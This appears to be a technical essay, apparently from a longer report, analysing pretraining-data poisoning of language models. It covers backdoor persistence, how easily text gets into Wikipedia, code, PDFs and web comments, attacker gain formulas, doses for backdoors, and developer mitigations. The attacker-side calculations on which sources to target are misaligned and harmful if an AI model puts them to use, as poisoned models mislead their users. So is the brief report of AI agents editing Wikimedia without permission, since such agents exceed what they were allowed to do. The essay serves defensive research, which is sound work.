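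Post-training can weaken the effect of poison much more quickly than further pretraining. Souly and colleagues took a GPT-3.5 Turbo model with the language-switching backdoor and trained it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the Pythia model. These examples targeted the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could target it only by luck.

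Ordinary post-training has had mixed effects on backdoors. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived it, but their jailbreak backdoor measurably did not. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied was weak after pretraining, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed it. It became much stronger once the model had been trained to follow instructions. In the largest model, with the more effective trigger, it succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after that training and on 92.7% after two further stages of clean training.

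Most of the poisoning's effect on preferences disappeared after Graf and colleagues trained their models on clean instructions and safety examples. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its preference shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

In the largest model, the advantage of extra exposures also disappeared after instruction tuning. Before tuning, raising the poisoning rate from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the shift from 11.2 to 19.0 points. After tuning, the shifts were 2.3 and 2.6 points, even though the higher-rate run had used the same texts a hundred times as often.

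## How easily outsiders can place text in each source

Repeating data increases a model's exposure to poison only if the poison has reached a pool. In the formula E = n × s × R, the developer's mixture determines R, while n and s depend on how open a source is and how much of its text the developer discards. The table compares the sources in Olmo 3, plus books, by who can add text, who reviews it, how long a bad addition lasts and when the developer's copy was made.

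| Source | Who may add text | Who reviews it | How long a bad addition lasts | Snapshot in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteer editors, mostly after publication | Often minutes, sometimes days or longer | March 2023 |
| GitHub code | Anyone, in a project of their own | Nobody in one's own project, maintainers in other people's | As long as the owner keeps it | September 2023 |
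| arXiv papers | Registered authors | Moderators, before publication | Usually for good | April 2023 |
| Academic PDFs | Anyone who can post on a site that the crawler visits | Depends on the site | Until the site removes it | December 2024 |
| Books | Authors | An editor, if there is a publisher | Usually for good | No separate source |
| Web crawl | Site owners, and commenters on some pages | The site owner, if anyone | Until the owner removes it | December 2024 |
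| FineMath | The same people, on sites with mathematical pages | The site owner, if anyone | Until the owner removes it | September 2024 |

### Wikipedia

Most edits to Wikipedia appear on the site before anyone reviews them, and volunteers then undo the bad ones. But developers usually train on a snapshot published by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site. If a bad edit is live when the Foundation copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site.

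In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how long bad edits to English Wikipedia last before an editor undoes them. They used the comments on edits from January 2021 to June 2022 to find those that undid an earlier change, then measured the time between the two edits. About half of the bad edits were undone within five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and 10% more than a day.

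For each article, the researchers then estimated the chance that a bad edit would still be there when the Foundation copied the page. An edit would fail if it came after the copy was made, or so early that a volunteer undid it first. The researchers could not know exactly when each page would be copied, so they used cautious bounds. The chance averaged 6.5% across all articles. They made no edits themselves because they considered that unethical, and they told the Foundation about the problem before publishing.

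The 6.5% figure is a success rate per edit, though people often quote it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter. An attacker would have to edit all 6.67 million documents in Olmo 3's Wikipedia pool to alter 6.5% of them. Carlini and colleagues left Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocks on abusive users out of the estimate, and they expected these to keep an attacker from reaching the full 6.5%. At the same success rate, altering 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits. Volunteers might notice a pattern in that many edits and undo them all together. The estimate doesn't account for this because it treats each edit separately.

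Two other assumptions make the estimate too low. The researchers allowed only one attempt per article, and they measured lifetimes only for edits that somebody undid. Their sample therefore omits false statements that no editor noticed, which have a far higher chance than 6.5% of reaching the snapshot. The estimate fits obvious vandalism better than plausible errors.

Zhang and colleagues get their figure of 0.27% for poisoning through Wikipedia by reading the underlying estimate as a share of the encyclopedia. The figure holds only if an attacker tries to alter every article and every word of an altered article counts as poison. Someone who adds one sentence to an article poisons far fewer tokens.

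Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia and found success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. English was harder to poison than 22 of the 35. The researchers attribute this mainly to it being easier to predict when articles in the smaller editions will be copied, so the difference is not evidence that their volunteers are less careful. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because many languages have less other text.

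Developers hardly check text once it is in the snapshot. For Olmo 3, Ai2 removed formatting and dropped documents of 25 words or fewer. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a set of models for programming in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They removed duplicates, malware and personal information from their code but did none of this to their copy of Wikipedia. For an altered article that reaches the snapshot, s is therefore close to one. Nearly all the protection comes from the volunteers, before the Foundation makes the copy.

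#### Changes since 2023

The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced the files that the estimate was based on. Its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now marks them as deprecated and directs users to a new export released in early 2026. The stated aim in the foundation's plan for the project, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, was guaranteed reliability, not protection from poisoning. The 6.5% figure describes the old system, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis for the new one, so the success rate could now be lower or higher.

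In March 2026, Wikipedia banned contributors from using AI models to generate or rewrite articles, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026), though they may still use them for copy-editing and translation. The ban gives volunteers a reason to delete machine-written text without first proving that it is false, but it doesn't apply to false text written by a person.

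AI agents have also edited Wikimedia's sites without permission. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported on an investigation into agents it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all of their edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas separate from the articles, and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation considers those edits potentially malicious, but thinks their purpose was to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.

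These edits show that automated accounts can edit Wikipedia without the approval it requires of bots, but they are not evidence that anyone poisoned its articles or tried to. The Foundation had difficulty working out who was behind the activity, and someone investigating a real poisoning attempt would face the same problem.

### Code

Anyone can publish code on GitHub in their own repository, or project folder, without approval and keep it there as long as they like. Changing someone else's project is harder because its maintainers have to accept the change.

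The main obstacle for an attacker with their own repository is getting its code through the later selection. Ai2's code comes from Stack-Edu, a selection from The Stack v2, which Lozhkov and colleagues built from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They used the archive as of September 2023 and took the latest version of each GitHub repository. They left out code with commercial or copyleft licences (copyleft licences require people to share modified versions on the same terms) but kept code with no licence. Owners choose their own licences, so filtering by licence reduces the amount of code but doesn't test whether any of it is harmful.

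Removing near-duplicates had a larger effect, reducing *The Stack v2* from 67.5 terabytes to 32.1, according to BigCode's public description of the dataset. *The Stack* (2022) reports that near-duplicates made up 38.6% of the files and 53.7% of the volume in the permissively licensed part of the first version. Lozhkov and colleagues kept one file from each group of similar files, preferring repositories that more users had starred or copied. This method would therefore usually remove an altered copy of a popular file and keep the original, but it would not remove a new file that resembles no other.

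People inspected the dataset only by file type. Fifteen volunteers looked at about 1,000 types and excluded 130. A malware scanner then removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Such scanners check for known malicious programs, so they are unlikely to flag harmless-looking text planted to influence a model.

The last step was to score code for educational value. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, made Stack-Edu from the 15 largest programming languages in the training set of The Stack v2. They had a language model rate samples of code from 0 to 5, trained a classifier for each language on those ratings, and generally kept files that scored at least 3. This reduced about 450 billion tokens to about 125 billion.

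The share of code kept varied greatly between languages. The first percentage column in the table compares The Stack v2's training set with the collection after near-duplicates were removed, and the second shows the effect of the educational score. The last column multiplies these two percentages, but the result is only a rough guide because one is based on files and the other on tokens.

| Language | Files kept for the training set | Tokens kept by the educational score | Both steps |
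|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 99% | 43% | 43% |
| Java | 40% | 92% | 37% |
| C++ | 98% | 23% | 22% |
| JavaScript | 61% | 25% | 15% |

Java and JavaScript lost many files at the first step because Lozhkov and colleagues capped both languages so that they would not dominate the collection. Java lost little at the second step because Ben Allal and colleagues found that a lower score threshold of 2 worked better for it.

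An ordinary Python file that was not a near-duplicate thus had roughly a two-in-five chance of reaching Stack-Edu. Nobody has measured the chance for poisoned files. Files score higher if they are well documented and useful for teaching, and a harmful file can be both, just as a harmful web page can get a high quality score.

Hugging Face released a newer collection in 2026. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the full version, which has more than 110 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories. The training version has 15.9 terabytes from 173 million repositories, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Filtering removed about 86% of the volume but kept at least some code from 77% of the repositories. The 77% figure is more relevant to an outsider with one repository.

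### Papers and books

arXiv is a public archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Authors need an account, and newcomers to a field usually need the endorsement of an established author. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they do not referee it. This makes it slow and conspicuous to submit many false papers, though a single careful one might well get through. An author can withdraw a paper later, but the earlier versions normally stay public.

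As with Wikipedia, developers rely heavily on this earlier review. Lozhkov and colleagues did not remove duplicates from their copy of arXiv or scan it for malicious code, and the only personal information they removed was email addresses.

Outsiders can place text much more easily in academic PDFs, which supplied 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Ai2 collected 238 million different PDFs by crawling academic sites and paper repositories itself, rather than taking them from a moderated archive. Some of these sites publish only refereed papers, but others let students and staff post whatever they like.

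*Olmo 3* describes how Ai2 reduced this collection:

1. Removing spam, documents in other languages and files with unreadable text left 160 million.
2. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million.
3. Removing documents with sensitive personal information left 148 million.
4. Removing further documents in other languages, and those made up largely of tables or numbers, left 108 million.

About 45% of the PDFs remained. None of the steps checked whether a journal had accepted a document or whether its claims were true. In the third step, Ai2 used language models to identify each document's type, but only to decide whether it was meant for the public. This let Ai2 keep a research article that included its authors' names but remove a bank statement.

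The usual barrier to placing text in books is the publisher, who has to invest time and money in each title. Self-publishing avoids this barrier, and BookCorpusOpen, which Stability AI repeated six times, consists of self-published books. Some developers also collect books straight from the web. Lozhkov and colleagues downloaded 3,541 programming books from links in a community-maintained list, so the list's maintainers did the selecting that a publisher normally does.

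### The web crawl

The open web has no common review process. Anyone can publish a website, and visitors can often comment on other people's sites. The main barriers to getting text into the training data are that a crawler has to visit the page and the text has to pass the developer's filters.

Before looking for duplicates, Ai2 removed 84.6% of its 252.6 billion captured pages with simple filters on address, length, format, repetition and language. A new English page that reads normally would be more likely to pass than the average page, because the total includes spam and pages in other languages.

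#### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text reaches a training set. They searched 181,857 pages sampled from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection for signs of a comment system and found such signs on 3.4% of them. They then ran pages with simulated poisoned comments through text extraction and the filters used for Olmo 3.

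The table follows 190,000 pages through these stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality threshold for its topic | 47.1% | 250 |

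The last three stages together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the pass rates of all five stages gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, the number that installed the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would end as soon as the attacker found no comment form, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Like the 6.5% for Wikipedia, the 0.13% is a success rate. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, but that comparison applies to an attacker who has tried every page.

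The filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison, since only 7.2% of pages passed even with their original comments. The format and language rules together passed 11.6% of pages with comments, fairly close to the 15.4% that Ai2 kept from the whole crawl at a similar stage.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker at the first stage. Graf and colleagues counted a page as open if it had a comment system, but a site may close old discussions, hold comments for a moderator or block automated posts. In their separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, 250 inclusions would take more than 800,000 attempts. The 23% figure is uncertain because the separate count found 372,883 pages with comments in half as many crawl files as the main sample, about 60 times as many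 pages as the main sample implies.

The team posted its test comments only on its own local installations of WordPress, a common publishing system, configured to allow anonymous comments. The simulation therefore measures extraction and filtering fairly directly, but not whether site owners would have accepted the comments or how soon they would have deleted them. It also covers only one set of filters, and other developers' filters could let through more comments or fewer.

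Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Almost all the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and still found no text written by an advertiser in the main page, mostly because browsers keep advertisements in separate frames.

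#### Mathematical pages

FineMath, the most repeated source in Olmo 3, draws on the same web but has an extra selection step. Ben Allal and colleagues first looked for websites that already had several pages with mathematical content, then collected more pages from those sites. They extracted text from 7.1 billion pages and kept 21.4 million (0.3%) in the version that Ai2 used. That percentage is a poor estimate of s for someone writing about mathematics, since most of the discarded pages were probably about something else.

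The final choice depended on a classifier that looked for step-by-step reasoning at a middle school or high school level but did not check whether the reasoning was correct. The site requirement excludes a single page on an otherwise unrelated website, but it does not exclude the owner of a qualifying site or an outsider who can write on one.

### The age of the snapshot

Ai2 published *Olmo 3* in December 2025, but the training data's copy of Wikipedia ends in March 2023 and its copy of arXiv ends in April 2023. Text added to either site after those dates could not enter through these sources. A false statement added to Wikipedia in 2024 could still enter through a copy elsewhere on the web, because the web crawl continued until the end of that year.

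These copies are old because developers reuse each other's data. Ai2 took Wikipedia from its earlier Dolma corpus and arXiv papers from RedPajama by way of another dataset. Lozhkov and colleagues also used RedPajama's arXiv papers, along with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Attackers can't add text to a copy that has already been made, but a bad edit in one popular copy can reach several models, years after volunteers have corrected the article.

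The web crawl combines 104 snapshots taken at different times, so a poisoned comment deleted from a page remains in any earlier snapshot that captured it. Ai2 kept only the latest of near-identical copies, so if the crawler returned after the site owner removed the comment, the clean version may have replaced the poisoned one.

A date protects a source only if its contents stay fixed afterwards. Many image datasets store web addresses instead of images, and Carlini and colleagues showed that a later download can differ from what the makers saw, for example after an address gets a new owner. They looked for signs that anyone had exploited this in two of these datasets and found none. BigCode also distributes The Stack v2 as a list, but Software Heritage calculates each entry's identifier from the file's contents, so an altered file would no longer match its entry. The text sources in Olmo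 3 are stored copies, so editing the original page doesn't change them.

Developers of closed models rarely publish the dates of their snapshots, and some probably use newer copies of Wikipedia and GitHub than Ai2 did. Text that an outsider adds today can reach only models whose developers have not yet copied that source.

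## Whether attackers gain by aiming at repeated sources

A high repetition factor helps an attacker only if text is not much harder to place in that source. The gain from one attempt, per unit of effort, is

gain = (p × R) / c

Here p is the chance that an attempt puts a poisoned document in the pool, R is the repetition factor, and c measures the money, time or risk of discovery the attempt involves. The result is the expected number of exposures per unit of c. The chance p is broader than the survival rate s in the exposure formula because it also accounts for text that a site rejects or deletes before any developer copies it.

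If each attempt to plant a document costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average per included document. A source that repeats its documents eight times as often as the crawl is the better target if its cost per included document is less than eight times the crawl's.

### Repetition compared with access

In published mixtures, models train on the most repeated text less than about fifteen times as often as on an average crawl page. The ratio was 7.7 for Wikipedia in GPT-3 and 8 for FineMath in Olmo 3, and it would be 12.7 for a crawl page in a top quality band that reaches the limit of seven repeats. A mathematical page in two pools could reach 21, but only if Ai2 did not remove the overlap between the pools.

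The chance of inclusion varies far more. The table combines the repetition factors with the 6.5% success rate that Carlini and colleagues estimated for bad Wikipedia edits, Graf and colleagues' HalfLife estimates for comments, and the share of ordinary Python files that reached Ai2's code pool. Pages with surviving comments have already passed a quality threshold, so their repetition factor is about 0.92 instead of the crawl's 0.55.

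| Attempt | Chance of inclusion | Repetition factor | Exposures per 1,000 attempts | Attempts for 250 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a random crawl page, and commenting if it has comments | 0.13% | 0.92 | 1.2 | about 200,000 |
| Placing a comment on a page that accepts it | 3.9% | 0.92 | 36 | about 6,900 |
| Editing a Wikipedia article | 6.5% | 0.68 | 44 | about 5,700 |
| Publishing a Python file in one's own GitHub project | 43% | 3 | 1,290 | about 190 |

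Inclusion rates in the table vary by a factor of about 330, but repetition factors vary by a factor of only 4.4. A Python file yields about 29 times as many exposures as a Wikipedia edit, and more of that difference comes from inclusion (6.6 times) than from repetition (4.4 times). The figure for code is the least certain because it comes from ordinary files. An exposure in a Python file may be of little use to an attacker who wants a model to favour one brand of car.

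A Wikipedia edit and an accepted comment yield nearly the same number of exposures, so the choice between them depends on the effort each takes. Suppose a program needs one second to try a random page, and a person needs ten minutes to write a plausible edit. The edit yields 37 times as many exposures as the attempt but takes 600 times as long, so the crawl yields 16 times as many exposures per hour. If a program could edit Wikipedia just as quickly, Wikipedia would yield 37 times as many, at least until volunteers noticed the pattern and blocked the account. The effort per edit therefore rises with the number of edits, which a single value of c does not capture.

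The formula also treats every exposure as equally useful. Backdoors seem to need a minimum number of exposures, so an attacker who gets 40 cheaply may still fail to implant one.

### Sixty documents in Olmo 3

Suppose an attacker already has 60 poisoned documents in one of Olmo 3's pools, so we can ignore what they cost and whether they would be included. The table compares the number of exposures these documents would get with the doses that Souly and colleagues tested for the gibberish backdoor, where 100 documents failed and 250 worked.

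| Location of the 60 documents | Repetition factor | Exposures | Position relative to the tested doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl, average page | 0.55 | 33 | Below 100 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 41 | Below 100 |
| Code | 3.0 | 179 | Between 100 and 250 |
| FineMath | 4.5 | 267 | Above 250 |
| Crawl, top quality band | 7 | 420 | Above 250 |

The same 60 documents that would probably fail in Wikipedia could succeed in FineMath. This assumes that each repeat has as much effect as a new document, which no poisoning experiment has tested. If repeats lost value as they do for ordinary text, the effective dose would be slightly under 250 documents in FineMath and about 360 in the top band. If repeats had no effect, the dose would be 60 in both, and the attack would probably fail everywhere.

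The choice of source matters only to attackers with a moderate number of documents. If each repeat counts as much as a new document and the threshold is 250, an attacker with more than about 450 surviving documents would succeed even at the crawl average, and one with fewer than 36 would fail even in the top band. If the true threshold were just above 100, the range in which the source matters would run from about 15 documents to about 180.

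The last row also assumes that the poisoned pages rank in the classifier's top 5%, which is the hardest step. If 60 poisoned pages ranked like ordinary pages, only about three would land there, so an attacker would have to write pages that the classifier ranks highly. FineMath's own classifier is a similar obstacle.

### Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia

At the other extreme, an attacker might manage to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Ai2 drew 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks for Olmo 3, so 6.5% is about 163 million tokens. That is equivalent to about 97,000 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens, but it is only about 0.003% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the run.

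This is nearly 400 times as many documents as were used to install the gibberish backdoor. As a share of the pretraining data, it is almost three times the 0.001% at which Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish attack persisted through post-training, but only a thirty-sixth of the 0.1% they used for their other attacks, including belief manipulation.

In Zhang and colleagues' shorter runs, 0.1% was 100 million poisoned tokens, fewer than the 163 million here. If the amount of poison matters more than its share, as the experiments on narrow behaviours suggest, altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would be enough for the attacks that persisted at 0.1%. If the share matters more, it might be enough only to make the model produce gibberish. Olmo 3's run was 59 times as long as theirs, and no experiment has tested belief manipulation at that dilution.

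However, few attackers could try to alter every article and fill each one they changed with poison. The average document in the Wikipedia pool has about 550 tokens. If an attacker instead added one 30-token sentence to each of the same articles, the poisoned text would shrink to about 9 million tokens, or 0.00015% of the run. The run would still include about 295,000 exposures to a poisoned sentence, though each would have a much weaker effect than the several hundred tokens of gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents.

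An attacker also doesn't need a campaign on that scale if the document count matters. About 370 altered articles, less than 0.006% of the documents in the pool, would give 250 exposures.

### The claim that Wikipedia could poison 0.27% of OLMo's data

Zhang and colleagues use the 0.27% figure to argue that poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining set is practical. The figure depends on Wikipedia making up 4.3% of OLMo's data, about thirty times its 0.14% share in Dolma's token counts.

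The gap remains when the data is counted in other ways. By Soldaini and colleagues' figures for version 1.6 of Dolma, Wikipedia and Wikibooks also make up 0.14% of the documents and of the bytes, and 0.16% of the words. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the model, lists 3.7 billion tokens for the same 6.2 million documents because it uses a different tokenizer.

The first 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on a smaller sample, which Soldaini and colleagues describe on their dataset page as roughly 1.9 trillion tokens from Dolma 1.5. If that sample kept all of Wikipedia, Wikipedia would make up about 0.2% of it. The next release, Dolma 1.7, used Wikipedia twice, which raised its share to 0.43%.

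| Training data | Wikipedia tokens used (billion) | All tokens (billion) | Wikipedia's share | Poisoning rate with 6.5% of Wikipedia poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' assumption | – | – | 4.3% | 0.27% |
| Dolma 1.6, whole corpus | 4.3 | 3,059 | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Dolma 1.7, after sampling | 7.4 | 1,715 | 0.43% | 0.028% |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 2.51 | 5,930 | 0.04% | 0.003% |

The corrected rate is thus about a thirtieth of the published rate for the whole Dolma corpus, a twentieth for the sample used to train the first OLMo, and a tenth for Dolma 1.7. Zhang and colleagues do not explain where the 4.3% comes from. They may have read 4.3 billion tokens as 4.3 percent, or misplaced the decimal point in 0.43%.

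A share close to 4% occurs in some short final stages of training. An appendix to *OLMoE* (2024) describes a later Ai2 model whose training ended with about 100 billion tokens of selected text, a sample Ai2 had also used for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 3.57% of that sample, from a single pass. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison 0.23% of that stage. Ai2 released the model in January 2025, after Zhang and colleagues had published their estimate, so it cannot be the source of their figure. Still, an attack through Wikipedia could exceed 0.1% for a short part of training. Zhang and colleagues scattered their poison through the whole run, so they did not test a concentrated late dose.

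The correction weakens the argument that an attacker could reach a poisoning rate of 0.1% through Wikipedia alone, but it has much less effect on the case that Wikipedia is a dangerous source. Even at 0.009%, the poisoned text would be 280 million tokens, nearly three times the amount in Zhang and colleagues' strongest experiments. Zhang and colleagues also note that copies of Wikipedia articles in the web crawl could raise the poisoning rate, and that an attacker could add other sources.

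### Wikipedia or the crawl

Attackers have good reasons to target Wikipedia even if we set aside the 0.27% figure. Nearly every published mixture includes it, so one surviving edit can reach many developers' models. Zhang and colleagues report that OLMo's developers did not apply their toxicity filter to its articles. Carlini and colleagues showed that bad edits have a realistic chance of reaching a snapshot. Copies and rewrites can add exposures.

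Graf and colleagues argue that the crawl gives attackers more opportunity than the encyclopedia does. Applying their 0.13% inclusion rate for comments to every crawl page gives about 12.6 million pages, compared with 6.67 million encyclopedia documents, which make up 0.067% of Ai2's pool. Commenters can also reach many kinds of site without knowing which pages a developer will use.

The comparison counts each document in the pool once, however often the run repeats it. This makes little difference in Olmo 3, which repeats Wikipedia only 1.2 times as often as the crawl. The crawl's lead falls from 1.9 times as many documents to about 1.5 times as many exposures. With GPT-3's ratio of 7.7, all of Wikipedia would instead produce four times as many exposures as the poisoned crawl pages.

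But no attacker could poison all of Wikipedia, because the 6.5% success rate limits the total to about 434,000 documents. The crawl figure is 29 times as large, and would still be nearly four times as large with GPT-3's ratio. Graf and colleagues may also understate this difference, because 0.13% is a share of the pages that an attacker tries, while 0.067% is a share of the documents that Ai2 kept. Most clean crawl pages fail the filters too, so poisoned pages would make up more than 0.13% of those that remain.

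Both totals measure the largest possible attack, so they matter mainly when an attack needs a large share of the training data. Either source can supply far more than 250 exposures, so an attacker who needs only that many should care more about the effort required to get each document included. An automated comment campaign probably takes less effort per document than careful human edits, though a person with a few plausible corrections to make might do better in Wikipedia.

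Neither side of this debate considers the sources with the highest factors in Olmo 3, which are mathematical pages, code and highly ranked web pages. These sources are repeated more than Wikipedia, and fewer people would remove a bad addition to them. This combination is more concerning than a high factor alone. An attacker who owns a suitable site or repository gets the repetition without extra effort.

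### A campaign of factual edits

Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, edits Wikipedia as a form of advocacy, and researchers have studied its effect on language models. The group adds sections on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and institutions, such as McDonald's and the African Development Bank. The additions are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, so they are not poison, but they are still useful evidence because a model learns from true and false sentences in the same way.

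In 2026, three researchers examined 125 of these edits. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is, and 90 unrelated questions about the same organisations. They ran three tests on small Llama models from Meta.

The first test involved no new training. The researchers took 36 of the edits and paired each with another section of the same article. They calculated how learning from each section would change the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, and compared that change with the one each question would produce. The group's sections made up 68% of the five closest matches for animal welfare questions, and about half, the share expected by chance, for the unrelated questions.

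For the second test, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model five times on 118 of the edited articles and 118 ordinary Wikipedia articles, in a different order each time. They estimated how the model's predictions would change if any one document had been missing. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for animal welfare questions were edited articles. The edits that ranked highly most often contained concrete details, such as a company's dated commitment to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

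The third test compared two copies of the small model, one fine-tuned on the animal welfare sections and the other on ordinary Wikipedia text. The table gives each model's perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Animal welfare text | Ordinary Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on animal welfare sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

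These results show that small models can learn from the edits and that the effect is largely confined to their subject, but not that the edits changed a model through pretraining. In the second test, half of the fine-tuning documents were edited articles, and in the third, one model was trained only on edited articles, whereas 125 documents in a pool the size of Olmo 3's would be about one in 80 million. Unsurprisingly, articles about animal welfare also affect results on questions about that subject more than unrelated articles do. The first test has the fairest comparison because it uses sections of the same article, but it measures a likely direction of learning instead of an actual change in behaviour. None of the tests measured what a chatbot would answer.

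The researchers nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped the most advanced models. They estimate that larger training sets could dilute the effect 15 to 30 times, but argue that other factors reduce this dilution to two to five times. One factor is repetition, because they believe every known mixture upsamples Wikipedia. They did not test this, and it is wrong. OLMo 2 used Wikipedia once in its main pretraining stage, and Olmo 3 used it 0.68 times on average. Together, the 125 edits would have produced about 85 exposures in Olmo 3's main run, not counting copies or rewrites.

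Their conclusion that dilution is a weak defence may still be right, for a different reason. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean text did little to weaken the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents. It is not known whether a fixed number of factual edits would behave similarly, and 85 exposures is fewer than the 100 that failed even for gibberish.

The campaign matters more for the other terms in the gain formula. Volunteers have little reason to remove a relevant, well-sourced sentence, so its chance of reaching a snapshot could be close to 100%, compared with 6.5% for a bad edit. That would multiply the gain by up to 15, more than any repetition factor in a published mixture. A group that selects true facts to favour its side could therefore get its text into training data more easily than one that spreads falsehoods.

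### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in many languages, raises a different problem of evidence. Some observers suspect that its operators write more for crawlers and chatbots than for human readers. Wikipedia articles have linked to its pages.

A link in a Wikipedia article does little by itself to poison a model through Wikipedia's repetition factor, because Ai2 stripped the formatting from its copy of Wikipedia, which normally removes the addresses of cited pages. The claim would enter the Wikipedia pool only if an editor had also written it into the article. The linked page could still enter the training data through the web crawl, where how often it is repeated would depend on its own quality score. If several of the network's sites carry the same text, deduplication would remove many of the copies.

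Chatbots have repeated claims from the Pravda network, but this is weak evidence that anyone poisoned their training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can repeat a claim from a Pravda page that the model never trained on. A Wikipedia link might also help the attacker by making the page easier to find or more credible. In that case the attacker gains from search rankings, and the repetition factor has no role.

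To tell whether a model repeats a claim because of training or search, someone could ask the same questions with search switched off, and compare models whose training data ended before the claim first appeared with models whose data ended after. If the claim persists without search and only in the later models, training is the more likely explanation, although the models could have learned the claim from other sites. Without such a comparison, the network is evidence that organised groups are willing to publish at scale, but not that repeated sources helped them.

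### Choosing a source without knowing the mixture

These calculations all use factors that an attacker would rarely know in time. Closed developers keep them secret, and an attacker can use an open developer's published recipe only against a later model.

Recipes change too quickly for that guidance to be reliable. Between Dolma 1.7 and Olmo 3, Wikipedia's factor fell from three times the crawl's to 1.2 times, while code's rose from about 1.5 times to 5.4 times. If getting a document included through Wikipedia cost four times as much as through the crawl, Wikipedia would have been the better choice for attacking GPT-3 but the worse one for Olmo 3.

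Spreading documents across sources reduces this risk but also the possible gain. Sixty documents divided equally between the crawl, Wikipedia, code and FineMath would have about 130 exposures in Olmo 3, half as many as if all were in FineMath. If the attack needed 250 exposures, spreading the documents this way would make it fail. An attacker also gets little feedback, because months may pass before the model appears, and the attacker can't tell from a failed backdoor whether the documents were missing, repeated too rarely or ineffective.

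The attacker that Graf and colleagues consider doesn't need to know the pretraining mixture, because a large comment campaign relies on volume. They warn that developers of open models may be more exposed because they publish their sources and filtering tools. However, Graf and colleagues tried to improve their comments with feedback from such tools and failed, which suggests that this knowledge helps a commenter less than one might fear.

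An attacker who wants to influence many models has another reason to care less about repetition. A document in a source that ten developers use once can affect ten models, while a document that one developer repeats seven times affects only one. This favours Wikipedia and widely copied web pages over a source that only one developer repeats heavily. Smaller languages may also be easier targets for this attacker. Graf and colleagues suggest that poison could make up a larger part of the available text in those languages, and developers have fewer clean sources to choose from.

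## What developers can do about repeated poison

Developers can lower the repetition factor to reduce how many times a model trains on poisoned documents, without having to find those documents. They can also be more selective about which text they repeat. No published poisoning experiment appears to have tested either approach, so the estimates here are based on the exposure formula and developers' measurements of model quality.

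### Lower limits on repeats

Lowering the limit from seven repeats to four cuts the exposures of a page in the top quality band by 43%. But if each topic must still supply the same number of tokens, developers have to repeat lower-ranked pages more to make up the difference. The table applies Ai2's upsampling curve, with its 40% cut, to a topic with the crawl's average factor of 0.55.

| Position in the topic's ranking | Limit of 7 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 1 |
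|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 70% | below 0.01 | about 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 70% to 80% | below 0.1 | about 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.6 | about 1.4 | 0.92 |
| 90% to 95% | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | 0.92 |
| Top 5% | 7 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Exposures from 100 poisoned pages spread evenly | 55 | 55 | 55 |

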